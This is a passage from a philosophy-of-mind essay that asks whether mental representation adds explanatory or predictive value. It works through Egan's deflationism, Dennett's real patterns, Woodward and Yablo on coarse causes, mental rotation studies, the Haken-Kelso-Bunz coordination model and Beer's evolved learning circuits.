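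On this view, much of the explanation comes from the mathematical function that a system computes. An adding device, for example, has physical states that we can map to numbers so that the states for 2 and 3 lead to the state for 5. Egan calls these numbers *mathematical contents*. They describe how the causes in the device are organised, and she sees little point in asking whether its states really represent them. Orlandi (2026) writes in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* that Egan compares them to the numbers on a scale of measurement. An object can have a mass of seven grams without any meaningful relationship to the number seven.

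In one of Egan's examples, the motor system subtracts one vector from another to reach for an object. Suppose a cup is 30 cm to the right of a person's shoulder and 20 cm in front of it, and the hand is 10 cm to the right and 5 cm in front. Subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives the movement needed to reach the cup, which is 20 cm to the right and 15 cm forwards.

The subtraction alone does not explain why the hand reaches the cup, so Egan adds what she calls the *ecological component*, general facts about the organism's normal surroundings. Here, one set of inner states reliably correlates with the cup's location and another with the hand's. Given those correlations, computing the difference is enough to bring the hand to the cup.

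The same account can explain a failure without saying that the person's brain misrepresented anything. Suppose the person puts on prism glasses that make the cup appear 10 cm further to the right. The subtraction now gives 30 cm to the right and 15 cm forwards, and the hand misses by 10 cm. If the cup had been where it appeared, the same movement would have reached it. The motor system computes the same function with and without the glasses, but the glasses disrupt the usual correlation between the inner state and the cup.

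For Egan, saying that a system represents something is a "gloss" on the causal account of how it works. People start with a question in ordinary terms, such as how someone knows where a cup is, and the gloss connects the causal account to that question. It also lets them classify each run of the system as accurate or mistaken, but it is not part of the theory. A reader of Egan's summary objected that if the question is already about knowledge or perception, the theory cannot do without such terms. Egan replied that the question can contain those terms even if the answer does not.

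The purpose also determines which gloss is best. The activity of the frog's retinal cells correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. "Fly" suits someone studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" suits someone studying how the cells help it survive, and "small dark moving thing" suits someone studying how the cells work.

Shea prefers "nutritious flying object" as the content of the frog's representation because the correlation with nutritious objects explains the frog's survival directly. The correlation with small dark things explains it only with the further fact that small dark things are usually nutritious. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, answers that the frog exploits all of these correlations equally, so a preference for the more direct explanation reflects the interests of the people who want the explanation.

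The frog example supports Egan on this point, because which content to use depends on what someone wants to predict, and neither choice shows the other to be wrong about the frog. To predict whether the frog will snap at a moving pellet, someone should use "small dark moving thing". To predict whether it will thrive in a tank where only pellets move, they should use "food", because the snaps will then count as mistakes.

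Egan makes the same kind of reply to bridging. She argues that the monkey's brain state correlates with the number of objects across many patterns of light and sound, so the correlation already unites those patterns. Shea responds that anyone who accepts all this has conceded everything he needs, and that only the label "representation" remains in dispute. Egan denies that the dispute is verbal, because she thinks the correlations and functions explain success and failure without content. But she and Shea would make the same predictions about the monkey.

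*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* draws a more radical conclusion from views like Egan's. If content explains nothing, the main reason for positing mental representations is gone, and some kinds of cognition may have no content at all.

### Content as something to investigate

Orlandi thinks that Egan infers too much from the frog and toad examples. Even if we can't say exactly what a state represents, it may still represent something, and what it represents need not depend on our interests. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. Similarly, a brain state could get its content from the system it belongs to. This comparison shows that content can vary without being arbitrary, but not which of the frog's three contents is the real one.

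Another objection is that the function a system computes may not be as objective as Egan assumes. Take a circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, it computes "and". If high means 0 and low means 1, the same circuit computes "or", because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that Egan has yet to say how she would deal with this kind of indeterminacy. If people have to consult their own purposes to decide which function a system computes, the function is no more objective than the gloss. This would be a milder form of the problem that Putnam and Searle raised.

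In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Miłkowski argues that we need misrepresentation to explain how agents learn from their mistakes. The car that changes its groove after several bumps is a simple case, since the mismatch now affects both whether the car crashes and what it does next. But the part that makes it stop responds to bumps, and Egan could describe the whole sequence in terms of the bumps and the mismatch. An agent that worked out which part of its map was wrong would be a harder case for her.

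Bechtel's reply is based on what neuroscientists do. When John O'Keefe and his colleagues found cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in particular places, they called them *place cells*. O'Keefe and others then treated this description as a hypothesis. They changed the rat's surroundings to see which changes affected the firing, and they studied how the cells contribute to what the rat does. If the description had only been a convenient way to talk about a mechanism they already understood, there would have been nothing more to find out.

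Egan can accept these experiments. She says theorists form and test hypotheses about which features of the environment an inner state tracks, and can do so without interpreting the state. If a cell that seemed to respond to a place turned out to respond to a smell, that would be a discovery about a correlation.

Researchers also recorded the cells before and after rats ran along a path, and found them firing in anticipation and recall of the run. The rat was not in the corresponding places at those times, so a correlation with its present position cannot explain the firing. Egan could instead appeal to the correspondence between the order of the cells and the order of the places, and to how the firing affects the rat's later movements. That account would be without content in her sense, but to say which cell should fire next, she would have to refer to places where the rat is not.

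## Comparing predictions when knowledge or computing power is limited

Researchers who record a rat's place cells measure only a small part of its brain and have no equations for the rest. The proof that representational content adds no predictions applies to someone who knows the brain's full state and dynamics. Researchers without that knowledge have to compare the two descriptions by what each predicts from their measurements and the calculations they can carry out.

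### Twenty-one units and a target

Suppose a simple agent has to move towards a target that appears on its left or its right. It has 21 units, each of which registers one side or the other and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The agent moves to the side that most units register.

Together the 21 units have 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible states. Someone who could read all 21 units would predict every movement correctly. Someone who could read only one would be right about 90% of the time, and reading three and using the majority value would raise this to about 97%.

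Now take someone who cannot read any of the units but can see the target. This person also knows that the units stand for the side the target is on and that they guide the movement, and so expects the agent to move towards the target. The prediction fails only if at least 11 of the units are wrong at once. The probability of this is

Σₖ C(21, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00000135,

where k runs from 11 to 21 and C(21, k) is the number of ways of choosing k units out of 21. The prediction therefore fails one or two times in a million, which is much better than the person who measured three units exactly.

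These figures assume that the units err independently. If they all took their signal from one sensor that was wrong 10% of the time, they would all be wrong together. The target's location would then predict the movement only 90% of the time, while any single unit's signal would predict it perfectly.

### The sceptic's rule and how to test it

A sceptic can reply that this person did not need to know about the units. The rule "the agent moves to the side the target is on" gives the same predictions and fails equally often. It is an input-output rule, which links what reaches the agent to what the agent does without describing anything in between. As long as the units almost always agree with the target, nobody can tell from the agent's movements whether the units help cause them.

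An experimenter can find out by putting all 21 units into the states that normally go with a target on the right while the target is on the left. The input-output rule still predicts a movement to the left. Under the representational description, the agent now misrepresents the target as being on the right, so it should move right, and it does. If the units had merely varied with the target while something else steered the agent, it would have moved left and the description would have failed the test.

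The experimenter has to set enough of the units at once to see an effect. Setting one unit against the target raises the chance of a movement to the right only from about 1.4 in a million to about 7 in a million, so an experimenter who tried the units one at a time would probably conclude that none of them mattered. Setting ten raises the chance to 69%.

The sceptic can now offer a different rule. Suppose a unit is on when it registers the right and off when it registers the left. Then "the agent moves right when most of the units are on" also predicts the result of the experiment, without mentioning what the units stand for. For this agent, the new rule is just as short and accurate. The experiment shows that a good prediction has to take account of the units, but not that it has to mention their content.

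Content becomes more useful if the units do not all work alike. Suppose 11 of them switch on for a target on the right and the other 10 for a target on the left. About half the units will be on wherever the target is, so counting them barely helps to predict the movement. Someone has to sort them into two kinds first. One way is to check whether each unit is on when the target is on the left or the right, which amounts to finding out what the unit stands for. Another is to trace how each unit affects the motors, without looking at the target. Both methods sort the units the same way, so a sceptic who can trace the connections loses no predictive power. In a brain whose connections nobody has traced, the first method may be the only practical one. Egan would say that this method relies only on correlations, and she would use it to make the same predictions.

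### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance was the model for Chemero's dynamical stance, says in *Real Patterns* (1991) that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, we can state the rule and then list the exceptions in 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot. A random scatter of dots has no description shorter than the full list.

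Two people may find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on what comes next using a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both can get rich, because Brown loses fewer bets and Jones's easier calculations let him make more of them.

The Game of Life shows how much calculation a description can save even when the complete dynamics are known. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all follow the same rule. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, and any other cell will be off. This rule and the starting arrangement are enough to predict the grid's whole future.

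One can in principle arrange the cells to form a general-purpose computer that plays chess against itself. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about ten trillion cells. Someone using only the rule would have to update trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand steps to predict a single move. Someone who knew which patterns of cells stood for which positions and moves could instead work out the best move and expect the pattern that stands for it. This prediction is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

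Here the representational description groups cells and also lets the observer use what they know about chess, such as that leaving a queen undefended is usually a mistake. That knowledge is not about cells, and it helps only because the observer knows what the patterns stand for.

### The perfect physical predictor

In an earlier essay, *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers observers who have no such limits. The example comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. If a stockbroker were about to order 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians could predict exactly how the broker's fingers and vocal cords would move, without needing to think of the broker as wanting or believing anything.

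Dennett argues that the Martians could still miss a real pattern, even if all their predictions were correct. They would miss it if they did not see that countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had almost the same effect on the market.

He also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her replies indicate that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate much more, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's ability to predict this without those calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

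One objection is that this shows only that talking about beliefs is convenient. The Martian reached the same prediction without referring to beliefs, so perhaps they reflect our limited ability to calculate. It would be odd if whether someone had beliefs depended on how well an observer could calculate.

Dennett answers that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. It works well for people and not for a lectern. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will not move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit.

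This answer shows that the pattern is objective, but it doesn't rule out discovering it through physics. A Martian could calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with a different finger, or if a colleague had made the call. After enough of these calculations, the Martian could group together all the ways of ordering 500 shares. Dennett is right that the Martians could predict what will happen without knowing which changes would have made a difference, but they could learn this by doing more physics.

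Dennett also distinguishes a pattern in what people do from a matching pattern in their brains. He considers the first beyond doubt and expects some version of the second to turn out to be real, but he thinks the reasons for believing in the second are not overwhelming. The agent with 21 units shows why success with the intentional stance is not enough to establish an inner pattern. Someone who has never heard of the units can predict the agent's movements extremely well by treating it as wanting to reach the target. To learn whether the units guide the agent, one has to compare them with the target.

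### When the detail stops mattering

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, has a precise way of saying which changes would make no difference. According to Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, detailed variables Y are *conditionally irrelevant* to an outcome E, given coarser variables X, if they meet three conditions:

- Some interventions on X change E.
- Some interventions on Y change E.
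- Once X has a fixed value, no further intervention on Y that is consistent with that value changes E.

In the example, X is the side that the majority of units register, Y is the list of what each unit registers, and E is the direction of movement. When the units are split 11 to 10, switching one of them can reverse the movement, so the list is relevant. But if the majority stays on the right, it makes no difference which units are in it, so the majority screens off the list from the direction of movement. It would not screen off the list from the agent's speed if the agent moved faster when more of its units agreed.

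Woodward claims only that the coarse description would be no worse than the detailed one if we had both. This gives him a further answer to the objection about convenience, because our limits explain why we want a coarse description but not why we can find one that works. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, whom he quotes, point out that a simple computer model can reproduce the flow of a fluid while ignoring most of what its molecules do. If every microscopic detail mattered, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer, and no simpler description would work, however much we needed one.

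The coarse variable may be a meaning. Dennett's example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour or style of its letters. A physical description of all the signs that would draw a crowd would have to cover every wording and typeface that people could understand.

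### Causes with the right amount of detail

The philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of *proportionality* is closely related. Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. It seems better to say the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because the target was scarlet, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too.

Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* defines proportionality using a counterfactual version of screening off. A possible cause x screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. A proportional cause screens off more specific versions of itself, and no less specific version screens it off. In the pigeon example, red screens off scarlet, but "coloured" does not screen off red because the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. Similarly,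 "most units registered the right" is a proportional cause of the agent's movement, while the exact list of units is too specific and "at least one unit registered the right" is too general.

Other philosophers doubt that proportionality picks out the best level of description. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that it can favour descriptions so general that they are almost uninformative. The pigeon might also peck if someone tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. The description "the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone stimulated its brain" would then be more general than "the target was red", and the pigeon would peck in every case it covers. Woodward replies that these are separate causes, because we can change one without changing the others. For example, a blindfold stops the pigeon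 responding to red but not to tickling. The general description hides this difference, so it leads to worse predictions about the blindfold's effect.

Proportionality also raises a problem for content. The majority screens off the exact list of units, but it seems to screen off their content too. As with the Sussex networks, an accidental copy of the agent would move the same way even if its units stood for nothing. Yablo calls this kind of problem the "threat from within". He answers that something can be a cause even if some rival screens it off. In a row of dominoes, the first domino's fall is a cause of the last one's, even though the last would still have fallen if the one before it had toppled without the first.

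Yablo also describes cases in which content may be the more proportional cause. In one, from W. V. Quine, we naturally explain a cat's jump onto a roof by saying that it wants to get there. Many brain states would count as wanting this, and Quine thought no manageable description of the cat's anatomy could cover exactly those states. The units that respond in opposite ways are a small version of this problem, although 21 units are few enough to list.

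In other cases, the effect depends on a match between an inner state and the world. Yablo imagines winning a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly true. He would still have won if the questions had been different, so the overall accuracy of his beliefs explains the win better than any particular belief does. The same is true of the agent if an experimenter sets all its units to the left or all to the right at random. We could then predict whether the agent reaches the target no better than chance from the target's position alone or from the units' setting alone, but we would always be right if we knew whether the two matched. As with the car and its groove, a sceptic can accept that the match matters without calling it correct representation.

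### When a coarse description predicts its own future

So far, we have used the majority only to predict the next movement. To predict further ahead without returning to the details, we need a coarse description whose current state also predicts its next state. This is possible if any two detailed states in the same coarse class have the same total probability of moving into each class. Mathematicians call a process that meets this condition *lumpable*.

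Three units are enough to show the difference. Suppose each unit copies what the majority registered at the previous step, with a 10% chance of error. For each number of units registering the left, the table gives the probability of moving to each other number.

| Units on the left now | 3 next | 2 next | 1 next | 0 next | Majority left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.972 |
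| 2 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.243 | 0.729 | 0.028 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.243 | 0.729 | 0.028 |

If the majority is on the left, it has a 97.2% chance of still being there at the next step, whether two or three units register the left. So someone who knows only the majority can predict its future as well as someone who knows every unit. This requires only that the first two rows give the same totals for the two classes, even if the rows themselves differ.

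Now suppose that each unit ignores the others and keeps its own state, with a 10% chance of switching.

| Units on the left now | 3 next | 2 next | 1 next | 0 next | Majority left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.747 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.828 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.163 | 0.747 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.243 | 0.729 | 0.028 |

A majority of three units has a 2.8% chance of being lost at the next step, and a majority of two has a 17.2% chance. Knowing only that the majority is on the left is therefore no longer enough, and its past helps to predict its future. A majority that has just changed sides probably consists of only two units, so it has a 16 or 17% chance of changing back. After a long run on one side, the chance of a change is about 12%.

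We can repair the description by recording how many units register the left instead of only which side has the majority. Which units they are still does not matter, so four classes can replace the eight detailed states. *Autonomy generalised*, which extends Woodward's account to dynamical dependencies, allows for cases like this, in which some details matter and others do not.

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) develop a more general theory of coarse processes that are self-contained in this way, and connect it with lumpability. They compare such processes to software. When a program computes c = a + b, c depends on a and b but not on the details of the transistors. Their method groups histories that lead to the same forecast. Sceptics can use it to look for useful coarse variables without asking what anything stands for.

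A variable that passes this test is not necessarily a representation. The first table would also apply to three magnetic atoms that each tend to line up with the majority. We could predict the majority's future without tracking each atom, but if nothing uses the majority's direction to guide its behaviour, the majority does not represent anything by Chemero's definition. A representation can also fail the test. In the agent with 21 units, the majority changes sides whenever the target does. If the target jumps unpredictably, we cannot predict the change from the majority's own past, so we have to watch the target to know what the units will register next.

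## Asking which description leads to new experiments

Researchers have to think of new experiments as well as predict their results, and Chemero saw that this creates a problem for his own view. Researchers who only fit equations to behaviour must wait for each new fact before they can extend the equations, while those who suppose that some inner structure produces the behaviour can ask what else it would produce and test for it. If supposing that there are representations keeps leading to good experiments, it might be a mistake to stop, even if the best explanations turn out not to need them.

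### The dispute over atoms

Chemero compares this with a dispute in nineteenth-century physics. Ernst Mach thought science should describe the relations between observable things as economically as possible. The gas law does this for pressure, volume and temperature. Ludwig Boltzmann explained such laws by the motion of atoms, which nobody had seen. Anyone who only wanted to calculate a gas's pressure could use the law and ignore the atoms.

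But the idea that gases consist of tiny moving particles suggested new measurements. In 1860 Maxwell calculated from the collisions of molecules that thin air should slow a swinging disc about as much as dense air does. The result surprised him, but it held over a wide range of pressures when he tested it. The gas law contains nothing about friction, so it gave no reason to run this experiment.

This history gives psychologists a reason to work as if there were representations, but not a reason to believe in them, because a theory can lead to correct results even if what it posits doesn't exist. In 1824 Sadi Carnot correctly concluded that the maximum efficiency of a steam engine depends only on the temperatures it works between, even though he reasoned from the false theory that heat is an indestructible fluid. Physicists had better evidence for atoms once Jean Perrin had calculated the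 number of molecules in a given amount of matter in several independent ways and got similar answers.

### Turning an object in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes forming an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object in different orientations, and the other half showed mirror-image objects that no rotation could make match. Each person judged 1,600 pairs, pulling one lever for "same" and another for "different".

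If people compare two objects by imagining one turning until it lines up with the other, and can only turn it at a limited speed, the time they need should increase steadily with the angle between the objects. For matching pairs, response time rose in a straight line from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. The average speed was roughly 60° per second, and only 3.2% of the answers were wrong.

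In half of the matching pairs, one drawing was a tilted copy of the other. In the rest, the object had turned in depth, which changes the drawing in a more complicated way. People took no longer over these pairs, though they would presumably have found them harder if they had been comparing the drawings as flat patterns. The time they took depended on the angle between the objects that the drawings portrayed.

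This may not have been a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* presents rotation as Shepard's hypothesis, which the results supported, but Shepard and Metzler credit the explanation to the people they tested, who all said they had imagined one object turning. The idea did influence the design, though. Shepard and Metzler used mirror images so that nobody could answer by spotting a distinctive feature instead of rotating the object.

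Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter later tracked people's eyes and proposed a rival explanation, that larger angles take longer because people look back and forth between the drawings more often. This can't explain the result of an experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Shepard showed people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. People again took longer to answer when the tilt was larger, though the time didn't increase linearly.

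Cooper and Shepard also told people in advance which letter would appear and gave them a second to prepare for its tilt. If people rotate an image, they can do so before the letter appears, and its tilt should then not affect how quickly they answer. People answered in about 0.4 seconds at every tilt. The representational hypothesis suggested both this experiment and its result.

### The dynamical reply

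Chemero's reply is that dynamical models can guide research too. His main example is the equation for finger-wagging. Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, based it on a potential:

V = −a cosφ − b cos2φ

Here φ is the relative phase of the fingers, which is 0° when they move in phase and 180° when they are half a cycle apart. One can picture V as the height of a landscape and φ as the position of a ball that rolls downhill. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The ball moves at a rate equal to the downhill slope:

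dφ/dt = −dV/dφ = −a sinφ − 2b sin2φ = −sinφ (a + 4b cosφ)

The last step uses the fact that sin2φ = 2 sinφ cosφ.

At 180° the sine is zero, so the ball can rest there. Suppose something pushes it a small distance x away, measured in radians. Then sinφ is about −x and cosφ is about −1, which gives

dx/dt ≈ (a − 4b)x

A small push away from 180° dies away only if 4b is greater than a, so the out-of-phase pattern is stable only when b/a exceeds 1/4. Near 0° the same reasoning gives dx/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)x, so the in-phase pattern is stable at any speed. As people speed up, b/a drops below 1/4, the out-of-phase pattern becomes unstable and they switch to the in-phase pattern.

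### What the model predicted

Chemero's book lists this switch among the model's predictions, but Kelso had reported it in 1981 and 1984, and the model was built to reproduce it. Zednik also counts as a prediction the finding that people do not switch back when they slow down again. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, list this second result among the findings the model had to capture, and say that a model has little value if it only reproduces what people built into it. *The Haken-Kelso-Bunz (HKB) model* (2021), a short retrospective, similarly distinguishes the known facts the model accommodated from the new ones it predicted.

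One new prediction was that people would recover more slowly from a disturbance as they approached the switch. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5 per second. A small deviation from the out-of-phase pattern then shrinks at a rate of 4b − a = 1 per second, so it halves in about 0.7 seconds. If the fingers speed up until b = 0.3, the rate falls to 0.2 per second and halving takes about 3.5 seconds.

The model also predicted that fluctuations would grow. Small random disturbances push the fingers off their pattern, and their effects accumulate when recovery is slow. If the disturbances stay equally strong, the spread of φ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the recovery rate. In this example, the spread more than doubles as b falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A large enough fluctuation can carry the ball over the hump and cause the switch before b/a reaches 1/4. According to Fuchs and Kelso,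 experiments have confirmed all of these effects, and measurements of the recovery time agree remarkably well with the theory.

Other predictions concern limbs with different natural frequencies, such as an arm and a leg. The difference adds a constant to the equation for dφ/dt, so the limbs no longer settle at exactly 0° or 180°. If the constant is 0.1 radians per second, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the out-of-phase pattern shifts by about 6° and the in-phase pattern by about 2°. When b falls to 0.4, the out-of-phase shift grows to about 10° while the in-phase shift hardly changes. If the natural frequencies differ enough, neither pattern is stable and the relative phase keeps drifting. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments agree with these predictions too.

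These results are evidence against a simple representational theory, that the brain stores a motor program for each pattern and switches programs at a certain speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. That theory gives no particular reason to measure how quickly people recover from a push just before the switch. It could accommodate the slower recovery once it was found, but researchers looked for it because of the dynamical theory.

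### Port's extension and Wilson's complaint

Researchers have since applied versions of the model to attention, handedness, learning and much else. One of Chemero's examples is Robert Port's 2003 work on speech. When people repeat a short phrase to a regular beat, stressed syllables tend to fall at a few favoured points in the cycle. A syllable's position in the cycle can be treated as a relative phase, but the original potential has too few attractors to account for all the favoured points. Its attractors are its minima. The slope is zero only where sinφ = 0 or cosφ = −a/4b, which gives at most four points, and because minima and maxima alternate, at most two of these are minima. Port's data had four favoured phases, including two besides 0° and 180°, so he added a term to the potential to produce them.

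The extension has served mainly as an example of the model's range. Zednik cites it this way, as does Chemero in *Dynamics, Data, and Noise in the Cognitive Sciences*, and both refer only to Port's 2003 article. With the extra term, the same kind of equation can describe speech rhythm. But Port added the term because of attractors he had already found, so those attractors are not evidence that the model leads to discoveries.

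Andrew Wilson, a psychologist who shares Chemero's hope of doing without representations, made this complaint about most of the extensions. When the model failed to fit the effects of handedness and attention, for example, researchers added two sine terms and adjusted their sizes. Wilson also said that an extension to learning made predictions that failed, since people learn new patterns more easily near 0° than near 180°. He thought the model was an odd guide to discovery because Kelso himself had called his approach phenomenological, or purely descriptive.

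The complaint about learning partly supports Chemero, because even a false prediction gives people something to test, which mere curve-fitting would not. Wilson objects that researchers kept the model when they should have replaced it, though he later conceded that it had led people to ask new questions and measure new things. Chemero agreed that a theory is a better guide than a flexible set of models, but maintained that models alone have inspired plenty of successful research.

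Wilson prefers James Gibson's ecological psychology, an alternative that Chemero also recommends, which studies the information that animals pick up from their surroundings. In one experiment, two people who moved their limbs while watching each other showed the same switch as one person wagging two fingers. No nerves connect the two people, so the coupling must depend on what they see. The original model includes a coupling but does not specify what information it uses. Geoffrey Bingham's model specifies this information, and in it relative phase is harder to perceive when the limbs move at very different velocities, as they do out of phase. This could explain why out-of-phase movement breaks down at high speed, and it suggests testing how well people can judge relative phase just by watching.

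Chemero gives a different kind of example from his own laboratory. The philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that we experience a tool in smooth use as part of ourselves. Chemero, Dobromir Dotov and Lin Nie predicted that a person and a working computer mouse would form a single, tightly interacting system, and that the person's hand movements would therefore show *pink noise*, a pattern in which small fluctuations are partly related to earlier ones. People used a mouse to herd moving objects on a screen, and the experimenters briefly disrupted the mouse's connection to the cursor. The fluctuations in the hand's acceleration were pink while the mouse worked and became almost completely random during the disruptions.

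The hypothesis came from Heidegger, but dynamical research gave the team a way to test it. After several failed attempts, they designed the task around a method for measuring pink noise. Chemero acknowledges that people can also devise systems that produce pink noise without such tight interactions, so the result does not prove that person and mouse form one system.

### Did the predictions need content?

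The predictions about recovery and fluctuations follow from treating the switch as a loss of stability. They required neither content nor any particular inner structure, and similar effects occur in physical systems that have nothing to do with minds. Fuchs and Kelso show that the equation for φ can be derived from equations for the two moving fingers, but several different couplings would give the same equation, so we can infer little from the model about what goes on inside. Still, people who study only the equations for behaviour can discover what to test next, which answers the objection Chemero raises against himself, taken as a general claim.

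Mental rotation did require a hypothesis about an inner process, in which some state changes gradually and takes longer to cover a larger angle. A sceptic could state this hypothesis without saying that the state represents anything. But the angle is between the objects portrayed, and in the experiment with advance information the letter had not yet appeared. The easiest way to specify what the inner state had to match was to say that it stood for the letter at a certain tilt. Egan could call this a correspondence and make the same prediction. So the evidence supports an inner structure that corresponds to possible orientations of an object, and the idea of content helped people think of the experiments.

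Fuchs and Kelso also argue against motor programs by pointing out that people who can write with a hand can write legibly with a foot. This counts against the idea that the brain stores a list of commands to the muscles of the hand, but not against the idea that the brain represents the shapes of letters, since the two kinds of writing have those shapes in common.

Neither approach has produced all the good experiments, and Chemero no longer expects either to. In his later chapter he writes that it would be shocking if one style of explanation could account for all of cognition. This is more modest than his original forecast that dynamical accounts would provide the best explanations.

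Something like content also appears in an extension of the finger model. In *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement* (Kelso, Scholz and Schoner, 1988), four people wagged their fingers in one pattern and switched to the other when they heard a tone. To model this, the team added −c sin(φ − ψ) to the equation for dφ/dt, where ψ is the phase the person intends to produce and c is the strength of the intention. They took the other constants from earlier experiments and chose c to give switching times of about the right size. In the model, switching to the in-phase pattern then took 0.41 seconds on average, and switching out of it took 0.85 seconds. People also took about twice as long to switch out of it.

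In the equation, ψ is only a number that attracts φ. But an intention to move out of phase is about a pattern that the fingers are not yet making, and the researchers chose the value of ψ based on the instructions they gave people. *The motionable mind* (Kelso, 2025) proposes that fluctuations in the relative phase can reveal intentions. If so, researchers might be able to estimate ψ from the movements instead.

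A sceptic could replace the intention with a rule that the tone sets ψ to the other pattern. This works as long as everyone understands the instructions. If someone thought the tone meant "speed up", the rule would give the wrong value of ψ, and we could better predict their movements by asking what they took the tone to mean.

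## Running both analyses on evolved agents and on motor cortex

In most of the earlier cases, one group supplied the equations and another argued about representations. But a few groups have applied both dynamical and representational descriptions to the same system. Randall Beer and his colleagues did this with simulated agents, whose equations they knew completely. Neuroscientists have done it with the motor cortex of monkeys, where they can only estimate the equations from recordings.

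### A learner with three neurons

In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (2007), Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved networks for an agent that has to learn which of two foods is edible. Only food X is edible in environment A, and only food Y is edible in environment B. The environment can change without warning. On each trial the agent smells one of the foods for 10 time units, then should open its mouth if the food is edible and keep it shut if not. After a delay it receives positive or negative reinforcement. In a random sequence of trials, an agent that ignores the reinforcement gets at most half right.

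Each neuron i has a state yᵢ, which changes according to

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + sᵢS + rᵢR

The first term makes the state fade, at a speed that depends on τᵢ. The second adds up the outputs of all the neurons, where wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, bⱼ is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps each output between 0 and 1. S is the smell, R is the reinforcement, and the output of neuron 1 controls the mouth. A three-neuron network has 21 constants. Evolution set these constants, and they stayed fixed during an agent's life, so the agent could not learn by strengthening or weakening connections.

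Eight of the ten searches with three neurons succeeded. The best network scored 99.97% on sequences of ten trials in which the environment changed once. The scoring did not count the first trial after a change, when a mistake is unavoidable.

Phattanasri and colleagues calculated where this network's state would settle if each input stayed on indefinitely. With no input, the network has two attractors, each with a *basin*, the region from which states move towards it. When the state is in one basin, the agent opens its mouth for X and keeps it shut for Y. In the other basin it does the reverse. When the environment changes from A to B, the agent wrongly opens its mouth for the next X. The negative reinforcement then pushes the state into the other basin, and the agent gets the next trial right. The agent's memory of which food is edible is therefore the basin its state is in.

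Neuron 3's output is almost the same as the mouth neuron's in environment B and almost its mirror image in environment A. The two outputs together therefore identify the agent's environment, but neither does alone, so someone who recorded one neuron at a time could easily miss this.

For the second description, Phattanasri and colleagues recorded the network's state at the end of every smell and every reinforcement. The recorded states fell into eight clusters, which they treated as the states of a finite state machine, the kind of abstract machine Putnam discussed. Smells and reinforcements moved the machine from one state to another. Two of the eight states were unnecessary. The other successful networks implemented different machines, but all could be reduced to the same minimal one.

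This machine lets one predict what the agent's mouth will do without solving any equations. It also shows what the successful networks have in common, which is hard to see from a list of 21 constants for each. But it only summarises normal operation. Some clusters are not near an attractor, so a network might be unable to stay in them for long. The equations can be used to work out whether it could, and what a large disturbance would do, but the machine can't.

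The machine's states are labelled A and B after the two environments, but once the network has been analysed, the labels 1 and 2 would give the same predictions. The idea that the agent must keep track of its environment is more useful before the analysis. The agent gets no input between trials, yet the same smell will call for opposite responses in A and B. So anyone who knows that an agent succeeds can predict that its states between trials will fall into at least two groups, whatever its constants are. A sceptic can derive this too, because the agent's future depends only on its present state and its inputs, but the derivation still has to sort the states by which food is edible.

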